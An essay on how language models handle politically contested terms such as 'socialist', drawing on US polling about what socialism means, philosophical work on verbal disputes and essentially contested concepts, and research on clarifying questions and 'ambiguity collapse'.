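# How language models should handle terms that mean different things to different users

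## How one word comes to mean different things to different people

Many words in politics and culture, such as "socialist", "liberal", "woke" and "equality", have more than one common meaning, and which one a person has in mind often depends on their social circle. When people use these words in questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, the best answer can depend on who is asking. For example, the answer to "Is Denmark a socialist country?" is no if "socialist" means that the state owns industry, but many people would say yes if it means high taxes and a large welfare state. Two people who agree on every fact about Denmark can therefore give opposite answers because they define the word differently.

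A contested term is a word that different communities use in different senses, where the choice of sense has political or cultural weight. A community here is any group that shares habits of word use, such as a party's supporters, a religious group or the speakers of a national variety of English. A sense has to be specific enough to classify at least some cases differently from the other senses. For example, state ownership and the welfare state count as two senses of "socialist" because Denmark is not socialist in the first sense but, for many people, is in the second.

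In 2015 Lars Løkke Rasmussen, then the Danish prime minister, told an audience at Harvard that Denmark was "far from a socialist planned economy". But when the polling firm YouGov asked 1,347 US adult citizens in December 2019 whether each of 21 countries was more capitalist or more socialist, 36% put Denmark on the socialist side. Democrats were 8 to 10 points more likely than Republicans to call the four Nordic countries on the list socialist, while Republicans were 22 to 26 points more likely to call China, Venezuela and Russia socialist. The parties seem to have different countries in mind as the typical socialist country, because if they differed only in how freely they use the label, one of them would have used it more often for all of these countries.

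### What Americans mean by "socialism"

Pollsters have also asked about the meaning directly. In 1949 George Gallup asked Americans, in wording that Gallup has since reprinted, "What is your understanding of the term 'socialism'?" Gallup (2018) asked again in September 2018. People answered in their own words and the pollsters sorted the answers into groups. The main ones, in per cent, came out like this (each party's column includes independents who lean towards it):

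| Answer | All, 1949 | All, 2018 | Democrats, 2018 | Republicans, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 12 | 23 | 26 | 23 |
| Government ownership or control | 34 | 17 | 13 | 23 |
| Benefits and services | 2 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| Communism, or a modified form of it | 6 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Non-specific derogatory remarks | 2 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| No opinion | 36 | 23 | 24 | 16 |

The share of respondents who defined socialism as government ownership fell by half in seventy years. In 2018, another 6% thought that socialism had to do with being sociable. Anyone guessing a respondent's answer from party alone would be wrong most of the time, because no answer drew much more than a quarter of either party. Republicans gave the ownership answer more often and Democrats the benefits answer, but about equal shares of both answered "equality".

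These answers are first thoughts, so a person who answers "equality" may also believe that socialism involves state ownership. The results also depend heavily on the form of the question. In the same year, PRRI, a research institute that polls on religion and politics, asked people to choose between two descriptions of socialism. 54% chose a system that provides services such as health insurance and free higher education, and 43% chose a system in which government controls key parts of the economy. So government control drew 17% or 43% of Americans in 2018, depending on how the pollster asked. YouGov's *Socialism seen as the welfare state, not one party state* (2016) reports 41% for a large welfare state and high progressive taxes, 19% for widespread abolition of private property and 12% for a centrally planned one-party state. None of these percentages deserves much trust on its own, but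 the split appears in every poll, including a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,287 adults in August 2026. According to WKMG ClickOrlando's *Most Americans think the economic system is rigged* (2026), Republicans and independents more often mentioned government control, and Democrats more often mentioned equality, public services or fairness.

Asking people to classify examples shows more directly how they apply the word. In August 2026, YouGov (2026) gave 1,100 adult citizens a list of 24 things and asked which were examples of socialism. The most common choices were free health care for all (65%) and free college tuition (61%). Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to include public libraries (47% against 18%) and fire departments (39% against 17%), while Republicans were somewhat more likely to include rent control and free tuition. Perhaps many Democrats count any service the government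 already provides to everyone, while many Republicans think first of proposed new programmes.

Some pollsters treat these differences as errors. Cygnal's *How Socialism & Negative Emotions Are Driving the Election and Trump Defection* (2026), a campaign pollster's release, reports that 18% of likely voters define socialism as government control of the economy, and that most voters who embrace the label "cannot correctly define it". In *Are Americans ready for the reality of socialism?*, Bitzan (2025) reports a survey of 2,067 US students in which 34% defined socialism as state ownership and central planning, "the classic definition", and almost half defined it as active government and redistribution. Bitzan calls this confusion. State ownership is the older sense, but when only a fifth or a third of speakers use a word "correctly", it is hard to say in what way the others are wrong, because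 a word gets its meaning from how people use it. Still, people often defer to experts or dictionaries about words they half know, so some of these respondents might accept correction.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and connotation

Like many words, "socialist" is both ambiguous and vague. A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct senses. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A word is vague when it has one sense with an unclear boundary. The paper's example is "tall", which everyone knows refers to height, though there is no particular height at which a person becomes tall. Choosing one sense of a word removes its ambiguity but not its vagueness. Two people who settle on the welfare-state sense of "socialist" can still wonder how large a welfare state has to be,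 because there is no percentage of national income at which the word starts to apply.

Connotation is the attitude or association that a term carries beyond what it refers to. Americans describe "capitalism" and "free enterprise" in much the same way, as systems that promote opportunity, growth and innovation. Yet in 2025, according to Gallup's *How Americans View Capitalism, Socialism and Free Enterprise*, 81% viewed free enterprise positively and only 54% viewed capitalism positively. When asked about drawbacks, 23% named inequality or favours to the wealthy for capitalism, compared with 9% for free enterprise. "Socialism" has a stronger connotation than either, but it is positive for some people and negative for others. When Gallup asked for something good about it, 54% of Republicans said there was nothing, while majorities of Democrats and independents praised its public services or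 its equality. In the 2018 survey, one Republican in nine responded with an insult when asked what the word meant. The connotation also changes over time. Saad (2026), in *Socialism's Positive Rating Tops 40% for First Time*, reports that positive views of socialism reached a new high in September 2026.

Connotation also explains why people fight over pairs such as "undocumented migrant" and "illegal immigrant". Both labels refer to roughly the same people, and a speaker who picks one of them signals an attitude. In the Denmark example, the single label "socialist" might stand for two different things. Much research on political wording studies only the choice between labels, and its results apply poorly to cases like this. A model that replaces "illegal immigrant" with "undocumented migrant" changes the tone of its answer, and possibly the slant, but taking "socialist" in a sense the user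 did not intend can change its answer from no to yes.

### Essentially contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) thought that there are some concepts people cannot simply agree to define. Gallie's examples are art, democracy, social justice and "a Christian life". Gallie held that some of the endless disputes over such concepts are genuine: no argument can resolve them, yet respectable arguments and evidence sustain them. Philosophers had tended to attribute these disputes to psychology or bad metaphysics.

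Gallie illustrates this with an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles. There are no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each has supporters who call their own side "the champions" and try to win over everybody else. The supporters are arguing about the same thing, because they all accept one past team's way of playing as the model. They disagree because they weigh that team's virtues differently.

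Gallie draws seven conditions from this example. The concept must be appraisive, meaning that it credits somebody with a valued achievement. The achievement must be complex, people must be able to describe its worth by ranking its parts in different orders, and it must be open to change that nobody can predict. Each party must also know that others contest its use of the concept, and must have some appreciation of their criteria. These five conditions define the idea, but Gallie saw that people who were merely confusing two concepts that share a word might meet them too. He therefore added two more conditions. All the parties must trace the concept back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their competition sustains or improves the original achievement.

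Democracy fits Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept fairly well. Gallie lists three accounts of what democracy primarily is: the power of citizens to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of every citizen to reach political office, and continuous participation in public life. The exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Gallie hesitates over the last condition, wondering whether competition over "democracy" does more to worsen conflicts than to improve anybody's institutions. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, finds the same structure in medical "professionalism", where one camp stresses the doctor's autonomy, the other stresses accountability to society, and both claim the physician William Osler as a forerunner.

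"Socialist" fits Gallie's account less well than people tend to assume. It may meet every condition when socialists argue with each other, but in American politics at large it fails the first, because for about half the participants it does not name an achievement. It probably often fails the fifth too, since the polls give no evidence that a respondent who equates socialism with free health care knows that a neighbour equates it with state factories. "Equality" and "democracy" are better candidates. How strictly to apply the conditions is disputed, and Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, attributes later differences in interpretation partly to the obscurity of Gallie's original thesis. Where Gallie's account holds, no single use can serve as the standard one, and anybody who announces the correct definition is taking a side in the dispute.

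### Verbal disputes and the banned-word test

Where the account does not hold, the disagreement may be much shallower. William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being behind it at some point. Once the onlookers separate these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

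David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), develops a general account from such cases. A dispute over a sentence is verbal when it arises entirely from a disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means, and partly verbal when the parties also disagree about something else. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence. If only one of them believes that the Danish state owns most of the country's factories, their argument about Denmark is at least partly about the facts.

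Chalmers's definition is deliberately broad. It covers cases in which both speakers defer to a word's ordinary meaning and one of them is mistaken about what that is. This makes the complaint that voters cannot define socialism much less important. Even if everyone who uses "socialist" for a welfare state is misusing the word, the dispute over Denmark is still verbal, because the mistake is about the word, not the country. People can recognize this without first deciding whose meaning is correct.

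To detect such disputes, Chalmers proposes that the parties stop using the suspect term and its undisputed synonyms. They then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still dispute and that is part of the original argument, meaning that settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the original question too. If they find one, the argument had some substance, and if they can't, it was very probably about the word.

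Two people who disagree about whether Denmark is socialist can test whether their dispute is verbal by describing the country without the words "socialist" and "socialism". Both deny that the Danish state owns most of the country's industry, and both accept that Danes pay for health care out of general taxation and that Danish taxes are high. If they agree on every other fact too, the dispute was verbal, meaning that they disagreed only about how to use the word.

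They may well disagree about "The United States should copy Denmark". That disagreement is real, but for most pairs it is not part of the original dispute. Someone who uses "socialist" to mean state ownership could decide that the United States should copy Denmark and still deny that Denmark is socialist. The disagreement would be part of the original dispute for someone who won't call Denmark socialist because the word is an insult and Denmark seems a pleasant place. In that case, the test shows that the dispute depends on the word's connotation.

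Chalmers offers the test as a heuristic. It can fail when a language has no other words for the matter. This may happen with basic moral terms like "good", where people who can't use the word may be unable to state a real disagreement. "Socialist" doesn't have this problem, because people can describe what they mean in other words. In a variant of the test, people replace the word with numbered terms, such as "socialist-1" for state ownership and "socialist-2" for a large welfare state, and see whether they still disagree. Both parties could agree that Denmark is not socialist-1 but is socialist-2.

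The same confusion can make people appear to agree. Two people may both say that Denmark is socialist and mean different things, which Chalmers calls verbal agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on the site Read the Sequences, recommends making a word "taboo" for this reason. People who all use the phrase "Artificial Intelligence" may find that they expect quite different things when they have to describe what they expect without it. For a chatbot, this false agreement may be more worrying than a verbal dispute. If a user who takes socialism to mean state ownership asks whether Denmark is socialist and the chatbot answers only "yes", the user is left with a false belief about the Danish economy and no disagreement that would reveal the mistake.

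### Arguing over a word on purpose

Verbal disputes can still matter, and Chalmers gives "torture" and "terrorism" as examples. Whether an act counts as either may be a verbal question at one level, but the community's answer can greatly affect how people regard the act.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, challenge philosophers' frequent inference that if two people genuinely disagree, they must mean the same thing by their words. In R. M. Hare's classic example, a missionary and a group of islanders all use "good" as a term of praise, but the missionary applies it to the meek and the islanders to those who collect the most scalps. (Plunkett and Sundell disown the stereotype.) Hare concluded that "good" means the same to both because they plainly disagree. Plunkett and Sundell reply that people can mean different things by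 a word and still genuinely disagree about how to use it. They call this metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers press a view about how everyone ought to use a word by using it that way themselves, without openly discussing the word. A common illustration, which Landrum takes up in *Non-Epistemic Disagreements*, is whether the champion racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Two people could know every fact about the horse and still disagree about whether to call him one.

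In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast accepts that some disputes about value are negotiations over how best to use a word. But Rast thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the order of justification backwards when they say that speakers negotiate a word's best use on the basis of the social role it already has.

The disagreement over whether Denmark is socialist may be a negotiation over how the word should be used. An American who calls Denmark socialist may be trying to make the word respectable by attaching it to a rich democracy. One who keeps returning to Venezuela may be trying to preserve it as a warning. The party gaps in YouGov's list of countries fit this reading, and so do the answers about public libraries. But they fit a plain difference in meaning equally well, since we can't tell from a survey whether a respondent just has a different sense of the word or is campaigning for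 it. The banned-word test doesn't help either, because it bars people from mentioning the word as well as using it, so a disagreement about how to use the word disappears along with the word. The test would correctly classify the dispute as verbal, but the dispute may still matter. This complicates a language model's task, because "No, socialism means state ownership" sounds like a point of vocabulary but also takes a side on how the word should be used.

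### How a language model picks up a sense

A language model learns its words from many communities at once. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. That text includes economics textbooks, campaign speeches, party manifestos and forum arguments, and the writers rarely say which sense of a word they mean. "Socialist" appears near "Soviet" and "means of production" in some of the text and near "Nordic" and "free college" in other parts, so the model learns both patterns.

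When a user types a question, the surrounding words shift the model's internal representation of "socialist" towards one sense or the other. A question about nationalised steelworks shifts it towards the ownership sense. "Is Denmark a socialist country?" gives little context besides Denmark, which writers cite both as proof that socialism works and as proof that a country can be generous without it. The answer then depends heavily on which sense was more common in the training text and on what the developers did afterwards. They typically train the model further on sample answers, people's ratings of its replies and written principles, any of which can favour one sense, or favour a confident reply over a qualified one. The principles can themselves contain contested terms; Gur-Arieh and colleagues give "biased" and "legitimate" as examples. Developers can also define a term in the instructions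 they place before a conversation. But a model can come to favour one sense of "socialist" without anyone having decided what the word should mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model gives one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones.

A model can respond to the Denmark question in four ways. It can ask what the user means by "socialist" before answering. It can explain the competing senses and answer for each, saying no if the word means state ownership and arguably yes if it means a welfare state. It can infer the intended sense from the conversation, the user's wording or what it knows about the user, and answer in that sense. Or it can use one definition for every user, state that definition and keep the rest of its wording neutral.

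## The case for asking the user what they mean

The most direct way for a chatbot to find out what a user means by "socialist" is to ask before answering. Only the user knows which sense they have in mind. Any other evidence the chatbot could use is indirect and can be weak. A person's party, for example, is a poor guide to how they define socialism.

If a user asks whether Denmark is socialist and the model guesses which sense of the word they mean, the answer hides that assumption. A user who meant the other sense may end up with a false belief about Denmark and no reason to question it. By picking a sense, the model also takes a side, however slightly, in the argument over how people ought to use the word. Asking leaves the choice to the user, who can surely decide what their own question is about, even though they have no authority over what "socialist" means to other people.

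### Common ground and repair

People check each other's meaning all the time. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe conversation as joint work on common ground, which is what the parties know and know that they share. What someone says becomes part of the common ground only when both parties believe that the listener has understood it "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". In one recorded exchange, a speaker asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", the speaker says "yeah", and she then says no. On Clark and Brennan's account, the speaker had not succeeded in asking the question until she had checked it.

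Linguists call such checks and corrections repair. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026), a review of research on misunderstanding, cites a finding that somebody in a conversation starts a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, in similar ways across widely separated languages.

Clark and Brennan think that people usually look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as an "uh huh" or a reply that fits, rather than assuming it until somebody objects. But a reply can fit even when the listener has misunderstood. In another of their transcripts, one speaker mentions a "young gentleman" from the park and the other asks whether this is Joe Wright. It is, and the second speaker then admits to having thought at first that old Joe Wright, a different man, had walked in. If the first speaker had just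 used the name and the second had nodded, they could have gone on talking about different men.

"Socialist" has two senses here, and "Yes, largely" is a fitting reply to the Denmark question in either one. The user therefore takes the reply as a sign that the model has understood, and has no reason to start a repair. According to Abbaschian, people also start repairs less often when they know they are addressing an artificial agent, so more of the checking may fall to the model.

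The same theory also gives a reason not to ask too often. People try to minimize the total work both sides do to understand each other, and every extra turn adds to it. Changing turns takes more effort in writing than face to face, so people do more in each turn. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, found that speakers prefer to offer a simple description and have the listener accept it by letting the conversation move on. They repair, expand or replace the description only if they need to. How much understanding people need also depends on what they are doing. Someone who wants a model to correct the spelling in an essay about socialism does not have to explain what they mean by "socialism".

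### How people settle the meaning of a word

Speakers sometimes leave their topic briefly to settle what a word means. Myrendal (2015), in *Word Meaning Negotiation in Online Discussion Forum Communication*, studied this in Swedish forums and found that it starts when somebody either doesn't understand a word or disagrees with how another person uses it.

*Not Just Semantics* (Larsson and Myrendal, 2024) gives examples of both quick clarifications and long debates about what a word can or should mean. In one forum exchange, a user says they are against sexism, another asks what they mean by "sexism", and the first settles it in the next turn by replying that it means treating people differently because of their gender. In a thread about piercing young children's ears, participants argue over whether it counts as "child abuse", and each defines the phrase to suit their side. *The NeWMe Corpus*,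 a large annotated collection of spoken and online exchanges, also contains both kinds.

A chatbot's clarifying question is meant to start a quick negotiation over a word's meaning, the kind that comes from non-understanding rather than disagreement. In speech, this kind seems to be the more common. Larsson and Myrendal searched the spoken part of the British National Corpus for phrases such as "what do you mean by" and sorted 2,857 passages. Most had nothing to do with the meaning of a word, but by their preliminary count, 121 were negotiations that came from non-understanding and only 6 came from disagreement.

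In political arguments online, however, people may ask what someone means by a word to make a point rather than to get an answer. *What do you mean by negotiation?* (Noble, Viloria and colleagues, 2021) collected Twitter threads in which somebody asked a version of that question, and annotated 150 of them. In one thread, a user suggests that China has totalitarian tendencies. Another asks what they mean by "totalitarian" and, without waiting for a reply, defines it as a country whose people do not accept the government, then adds that acceptance is far higher in China than in the United States. The first user rejects this definition and asks whether anyone can start a political party in China.

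Even experts can find it hard to tell a request for clarification from a challenge. Two researchers annotated each thread and agreed 79% of the time on whether an exchange came from non-understanding or disagreement. Much of that agreement could be due to chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48. A user who sees one line from a chatbot has less context than these researchers had.

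### Repairing a concept with a machine

*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes a way to bring this sort of repair into work with AI. In its example, a person asks an AI to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The AI adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted fewer words and bolder shapes. They share much of the common ground, including which poster is meant and who will look at it. But they differ on which features make it "visually appealing", what those features should be like, how they constrain each other and which take priority.

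When an AI misunderstands a request for a poster, the person normally has to work out what went wrong from the poster itself. If they ask the AI to "make it less childish", it might change the colours when the problem was the amount of text. Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the system show how it interpreted the request, so that the person can correct the interpretation instead. The person can change it directly, for example by making legibility the priority, or add a fact, such as that the poster will hang in a school hallway. They can also suggest a different way of thinking about the task, such as designing for a children's museum rather than a birthday party. The correction is complete when any remaining differences between the person's understanding and the system's interpretation no longer matter for the task.

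In the Denmark case, a model could say that it is taking "socialist" to mean state ownership of industry, answer, and invite the user to correct it. This is still a guess, but the user can see the assumption. It takes less time than asking first, though it fails if the user skips the sentence. The proposal rests on theory and worked examples, so it is unknown how many users would bother to correct the model.

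### When a question pays

A small calculation with invented numbers helps show when a model should ask. A correct reading of the user's word scores 1, and a wrong reading that nobody notices scores −1. Asking a question subtracts 0.3 for the delay and the bother of replying, and covering both senses in the answer subtracts 0.2 for the extra reading.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth −1, and the model has a 70% chance of guessing the right sense. Guessing is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Asking has a penalty of 0.3, so it is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and covering both senses has a penalty of 0.2, so it is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the chance of guessing right is p, guessing is worth 2p − 1, so asking is better than guessing when p is below 85%, and covering both senses is better than guessing when p is below 90%. Covering both is better than asking at every value of p because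 its penalty is smaller.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) state the general rule from decision theory in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. A question is worth the expected value of the model's best reply after hearing the user's answer, minus the expected value of its best reply now. If the model can only guess, its best reply now is worth 0.4, so the question is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is twice the 0.3 penalty for asking. If the model can also cover both senses, its best reply now is worth 0.8. The question is then worth only 0.2, which is less than the penalty, so the model shouldn't ask it.

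The calculation assumes that the word has two senses, that the user knows which one they mean and says so, and that the model then answers correctly. It also assumes that wrong readings go unnoticed. If users noticed and corrected every wrong reading, and doing so took 0.5 off the value of the answer, a wrong guess would be worth 0.5 instead of −1. Guessing would then be worth 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, more than either alternative. So the argument for asking is strongest when mistakes are hard to notice, such as when the whole answer is "yes" or "no".

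The best choice also depends on how many senses the term has. Suppose "socialist" had five common senses, the model's best guess had a 40% chance of being right, and each sense after the first lowered the value of covering them all by 0.2. Guessing would be worth −0.2 and covering every sense 0.2, while asking would still be worth about 0.7, or a little less if the user had to read a long list of options. On these assumptions, asking is better than covering every sense once there are at least three.

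If the term again has two senses, but half of users can't say which one they mean, the model still has to guess for those users after asking. Subtracting 0.3 for the question leaves 0.1 in those cases. Asking is then worth 0.4 on average across all users, the same as guessing straight away.

| | Two senses | Five senses | Two senses, half of users can't say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
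| Ask | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Cover every sense | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An estimate of half is probably too pessimistic for "socialist". In Gallup's 2018 survey, 23% of Americans had no opinion on what socialism meant, and at that rate asking would be worth about 0.56. People who ask a chatbot about socialism may know more about it than the average respondent, or they may ask because they know less.

### Training models to ask

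Developers usually train models on people's ratings of single replies, which may discourage models from asking questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters rate a clarifying question lower than a complete answer that assumes one interpretation. A rater who sees only the question can't tell whether it would have led to a better answer.

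Zhang and colleagues therefore scored each clarifying question by the answers it led to. They used factual questions to which several human annotators had given different answers, often because they had read the question differently. The model wrote six candidate clarifying questions for each factual question. Simulated users, one for each annotated answer, replied to every candidate, and the model then gave each user a final answer. A candidate's score was the share of simulated users who got the answer they expected. The researchers then trained the model to prefer higher-scoring candidates. In a version where the model could also answer directly, a direct answer won any tie, so that the model would not learn to ask unnecessary questions.

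A test of the new method on three small models used 1,960 questions and measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the answers matched the full set that different users expected. The new method scored 33 to 37, depending on the model. Training on ordinary ratings of single replies scored 28 to 31, and answering without asking a clarifying question scored 21 to 25.

The models were much worse at deciding when to ask. When one model could choose between asking and answering, its choices matched human judgements 54% of the time on which questions were ambiguous, while random choices would have matched 52%. It also scored lower than the version that always asked.

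Zhang and colleagues kept every annotator's answer, which is useful for contested terms. Developers often keep only the majority's answer. If most raters took "socialist" to mean state ownership, a majority vote would reward the model for assuming that sense and make a clarifying question look like a waste of time.

Later researchers have tried other rewards. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) lists methods in which models learn from their own successful questions, learn from contrasting conversational moves, or earn rewards for whole conversations or for the information gained in each turn. Pranav M R and colleagues rewarded a small model for recovering missing details. They took long descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had another model rewrite the rest as a short request for an image. The small model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description,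 then wrote its own description. When it could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 28% to 78%. Training made no difference when it could not ask questions, so the model had learned to ask better questions and not just to guess better.

The trained model also did better with real people. In 456 sessions, 76 participants tried to reproduce photographs with the help of either the trained or the untrained model. They got closer matches with the trained model, after fewer questions and in less time. But in tests with simulated users where the trained model chose when to stop asking, it stopped too early and missed details it could have recovered.

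Most of this training relies on simulated users, who make the training too easy. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) points out that they tend to be cooperative and orderly because developers trained the underlying models to be good assistants. Making them less ideal has not helped so far. Pranav M R and colleagues found no clear benefit from training with impatient simulated users. *Not Every User Says It All* reports that models trained with simulated users whose messages were missing information served such users no better than models trained with ideal ones.

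Contested terms pose a further problem because a simulated user always has a definite answer in mind, while real users may never have thought about which sense of "socialist" they mean. Even a user who replies clearly may get a poor answer. According to *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), what models do after the clarification remains the bottleneck.

### What clarifying questions do to users

People will answer many questions if they can see the point. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou et al., 2020) found that users of an experimental product search were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average. Someone asking whether Denmark is socialist would surely have less patience than someone choosing what to buy.

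The quality of the questions matters a great deal. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search the web while a panel at the top of the page showed good, middling or poor questions. For a task about Bellevue, a city in Washington State, a good question was which Bellevue the person was interested in, with five listed, and a poor one was what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Poor questions lowered both search performance and satisfaction, though a later good question partly made up for this. People did best, and took less time, when the system showed only good questions and otherwise showed none.

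Good questions have a less obvious drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or finding a flat in Chicago. The assistant asked half of the people two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation, and gave the other half a recommendation straight away. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a requirement in the instructions. For example, a lock might take two weeks to arrive when the instructions allowed one week for the whole installation.

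The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the recommendations, compared with 81 in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39%. They missed mistakes more often in parts of the decision that a question had covered. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the questions had made the recommendations more personal, and these participants also accepted more of the correct ones.

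The experiment did not involve contested terms, but the same thing could easily happen with them. A user who has just explained that by "socialist" they mean a large welfare state may feel understood, and then read the model's claims about Danish taxes less carefully. If so, developers can't rely on satisfaction ratings to judge whether asking gave users a more accurate picture of Denmark.

### Objections to asking

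One objection to asking is that the user may not know the word has other senses. In one of the Twitter threads that Noble and colleagues collected, someone claims that the footballer Lionel Messi has scored fewer than five long-range goals. Asked to define "long range", they answer "Long range is long range". The question "What do you mean by 'socialist'?" would mean little to a user like this. The model has to describe the alternatives, because the user can't choose a sense they have never considered.

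A question about a political word can also sound like an accusation or a test of loyalty. People often ask what a word means as a way of attacking it, as in the thread about China. *Semantic conflict in online discussions* studied a Swedish forum where people argued over whether telling children about Santa Claus is lying. It found that taking a position on the disputed word was central to the exchange. A user familiar with such arguments may assume that a chatbot has a position too. The model can lower this risk by explaining why it needs to know, but probably can't remove it.

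Asking the user to choose between senses of a term does not leave the decision entirely to them, because the options the model offers probably influence the choice. In 2018, far more Americans defined socialism as government control when PRRI offered that as one of two descriptions than when Gallup let them use their own words. The two polls asked in different ways, so the options may not explain the whole gap. A model can also favour one sense by calling it the "real" meaning, by associating the other with an unpopular country, or by leaving a sense out.

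A bad clarifying question about whether Denmark is socialist would be, "What do you mean by 'socialist'? Actual socialism, like Venezuela, or just free health care?" The opening sounds like a challenge, "actual" and "just" imply that the first meaning is the correct one, and Venezuela has a strong connotation. The question also offers no option for a user who means something else.

A better question would be: "People use 'socialist' in different ways, and the answer for Denmark depends on which you mean. Are you asking whether the state owns most industry, whether the country has high taxes and a large welfare state, or something else?" This gives a reason for asking, describes each sense in neutral words and leaves room for others. But a reply that answered in both senses would be about as long, and the user would not have to write back to get it.

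## The case for setting out the competing senses

A model that doesn't know which sense of "socialist" a user has in mind can answer in each common sense and let the user pick. When there are only two senses, this usually takes the user less effort than replying to a question first. It also shows the user how the answer changes with the meaning, which a clarifying question doesn't. Someone who thinks a neighbour is badly informed for calling Denmark socialist may discover that the neighbour just uses the word differently.

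### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue for setting out a term's competing senses because a model that collapses them into one bypasses the deliberation and argument through which people normally work out meanings. Their definition of ambiguity collapse excludes cases like "I paid the money into the bank", where only one sense fits. They also accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful, and they object only when the choice causes one of the harms they list.

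One example comes from Iowa, where a law prohibited school library books that depict "sex acts". In 2023 a school district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book. The Bible is a borderline case because some of its passages might count as depicting sex acts, and a "yes" or "no" from ChatGPT hides that the answer is debatable.

People and institutions also choose between interpretations, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ from them in three ways. First, models are cheap and always available, so the way one system interprets terms affects a huge number of questions. Second, people may be more likely to treat a friend's answer as something to think about and a chatbot's confident prose as final. Third, an institution that settles a meaning usually follows a known procedure and gives reasons that others can challenge. In one American insurance case, the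 outcome depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". A judge would normally compare definitions and defend a choice in a public ruling that a party could appeal. When Judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model, it gave an unqualified yes to some prompts and the opposite answer to others.

The second difference is a guess about how people behave. Scale alone can't be the problem, because dictionaries also reach millions of people, but a dictionary numbers a word's senses, so readers can see that there is more than one.

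The harms occur at three levels: the process of working out a meaning, the output the user sees, and the wider community's shared language.

| Level | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Deliberative closure | People stop working out for themselves what a term means |
| Process | Pedagogical erosion | Learners lose practice at interpreting |
| Process | Displacement of interpretive authority | Developers settle meanings in place of people who must answer for their choices |
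| Output | Epistemic narrowing | Other interpretations, and cases that fit no category, drop out of view |
| Output | Normative smuggling | The model's value judgement replaces the user's and looks like a neutral fact |
| Ecosystem | Interpretive lock-in | An early interpretation hardens into the default |
| Ecosystem | Monoculture | Different models all settle on the same interpretation |
| Ecosystem | Breakdown of shared meaning | Groups use one word in different senses without noticing, or a word loses the openness that let them cooperate |
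| Ecosystem | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People get worse at living with unsettled questions |

The simplest reason to set out the competing senses of a contested term is that a model that gives only one leaves the user unaware of the rest. This is one form of epistemic narrowing. For example, some people understand "privacy" as control over information, others as information staying in the context where it belongs, and others as freedom from surveillance. A user who asks what the word means might benefit from learning about all three.

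Normative smuggling happens when the choice of interpretation depends on values but looks like a matter of fact. For example, a hiring manager asks a model which candidate is the most "qualified". The word could refer to productivity, leadership or getting on with the team, and the model names a candidate without specifying which meaning it used. The manager may take the answer as a fact about the candidates, when it depends on the model's choice of what the company should care about. Answering the Denmark question with a flat "no" hides a choice about what "socialist" means in the same way.

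A few companies make the leading models, and many other products run on those models, so a monoculture could arise. If these models all interpret a contested term the same way, other interpretations may gradually disappear, and people may come to believe the word only ever had one meaning.

Shared meaning can break down when a model interprets the same word differently for different users. Gur-Arieh and colleagues imagine a model that explains "equality" to one person as formal equality, roughly the same rules for everyone, and to another as substantive equality, which takes account of people's different circumstances. Both people may then say they support equality and assume they mean the same thing by it.

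### One meaning for everyone, or one for each user

If a model gives everybody the same sense of "equality", it helps that sense push out the others. Giving each user the sense they already prefer makes people more likely to talk past each other. Setting out the competing senses avoids both problems, because every user sees the same list and can go on using the word as before, knowing that other people may mean something else by it.

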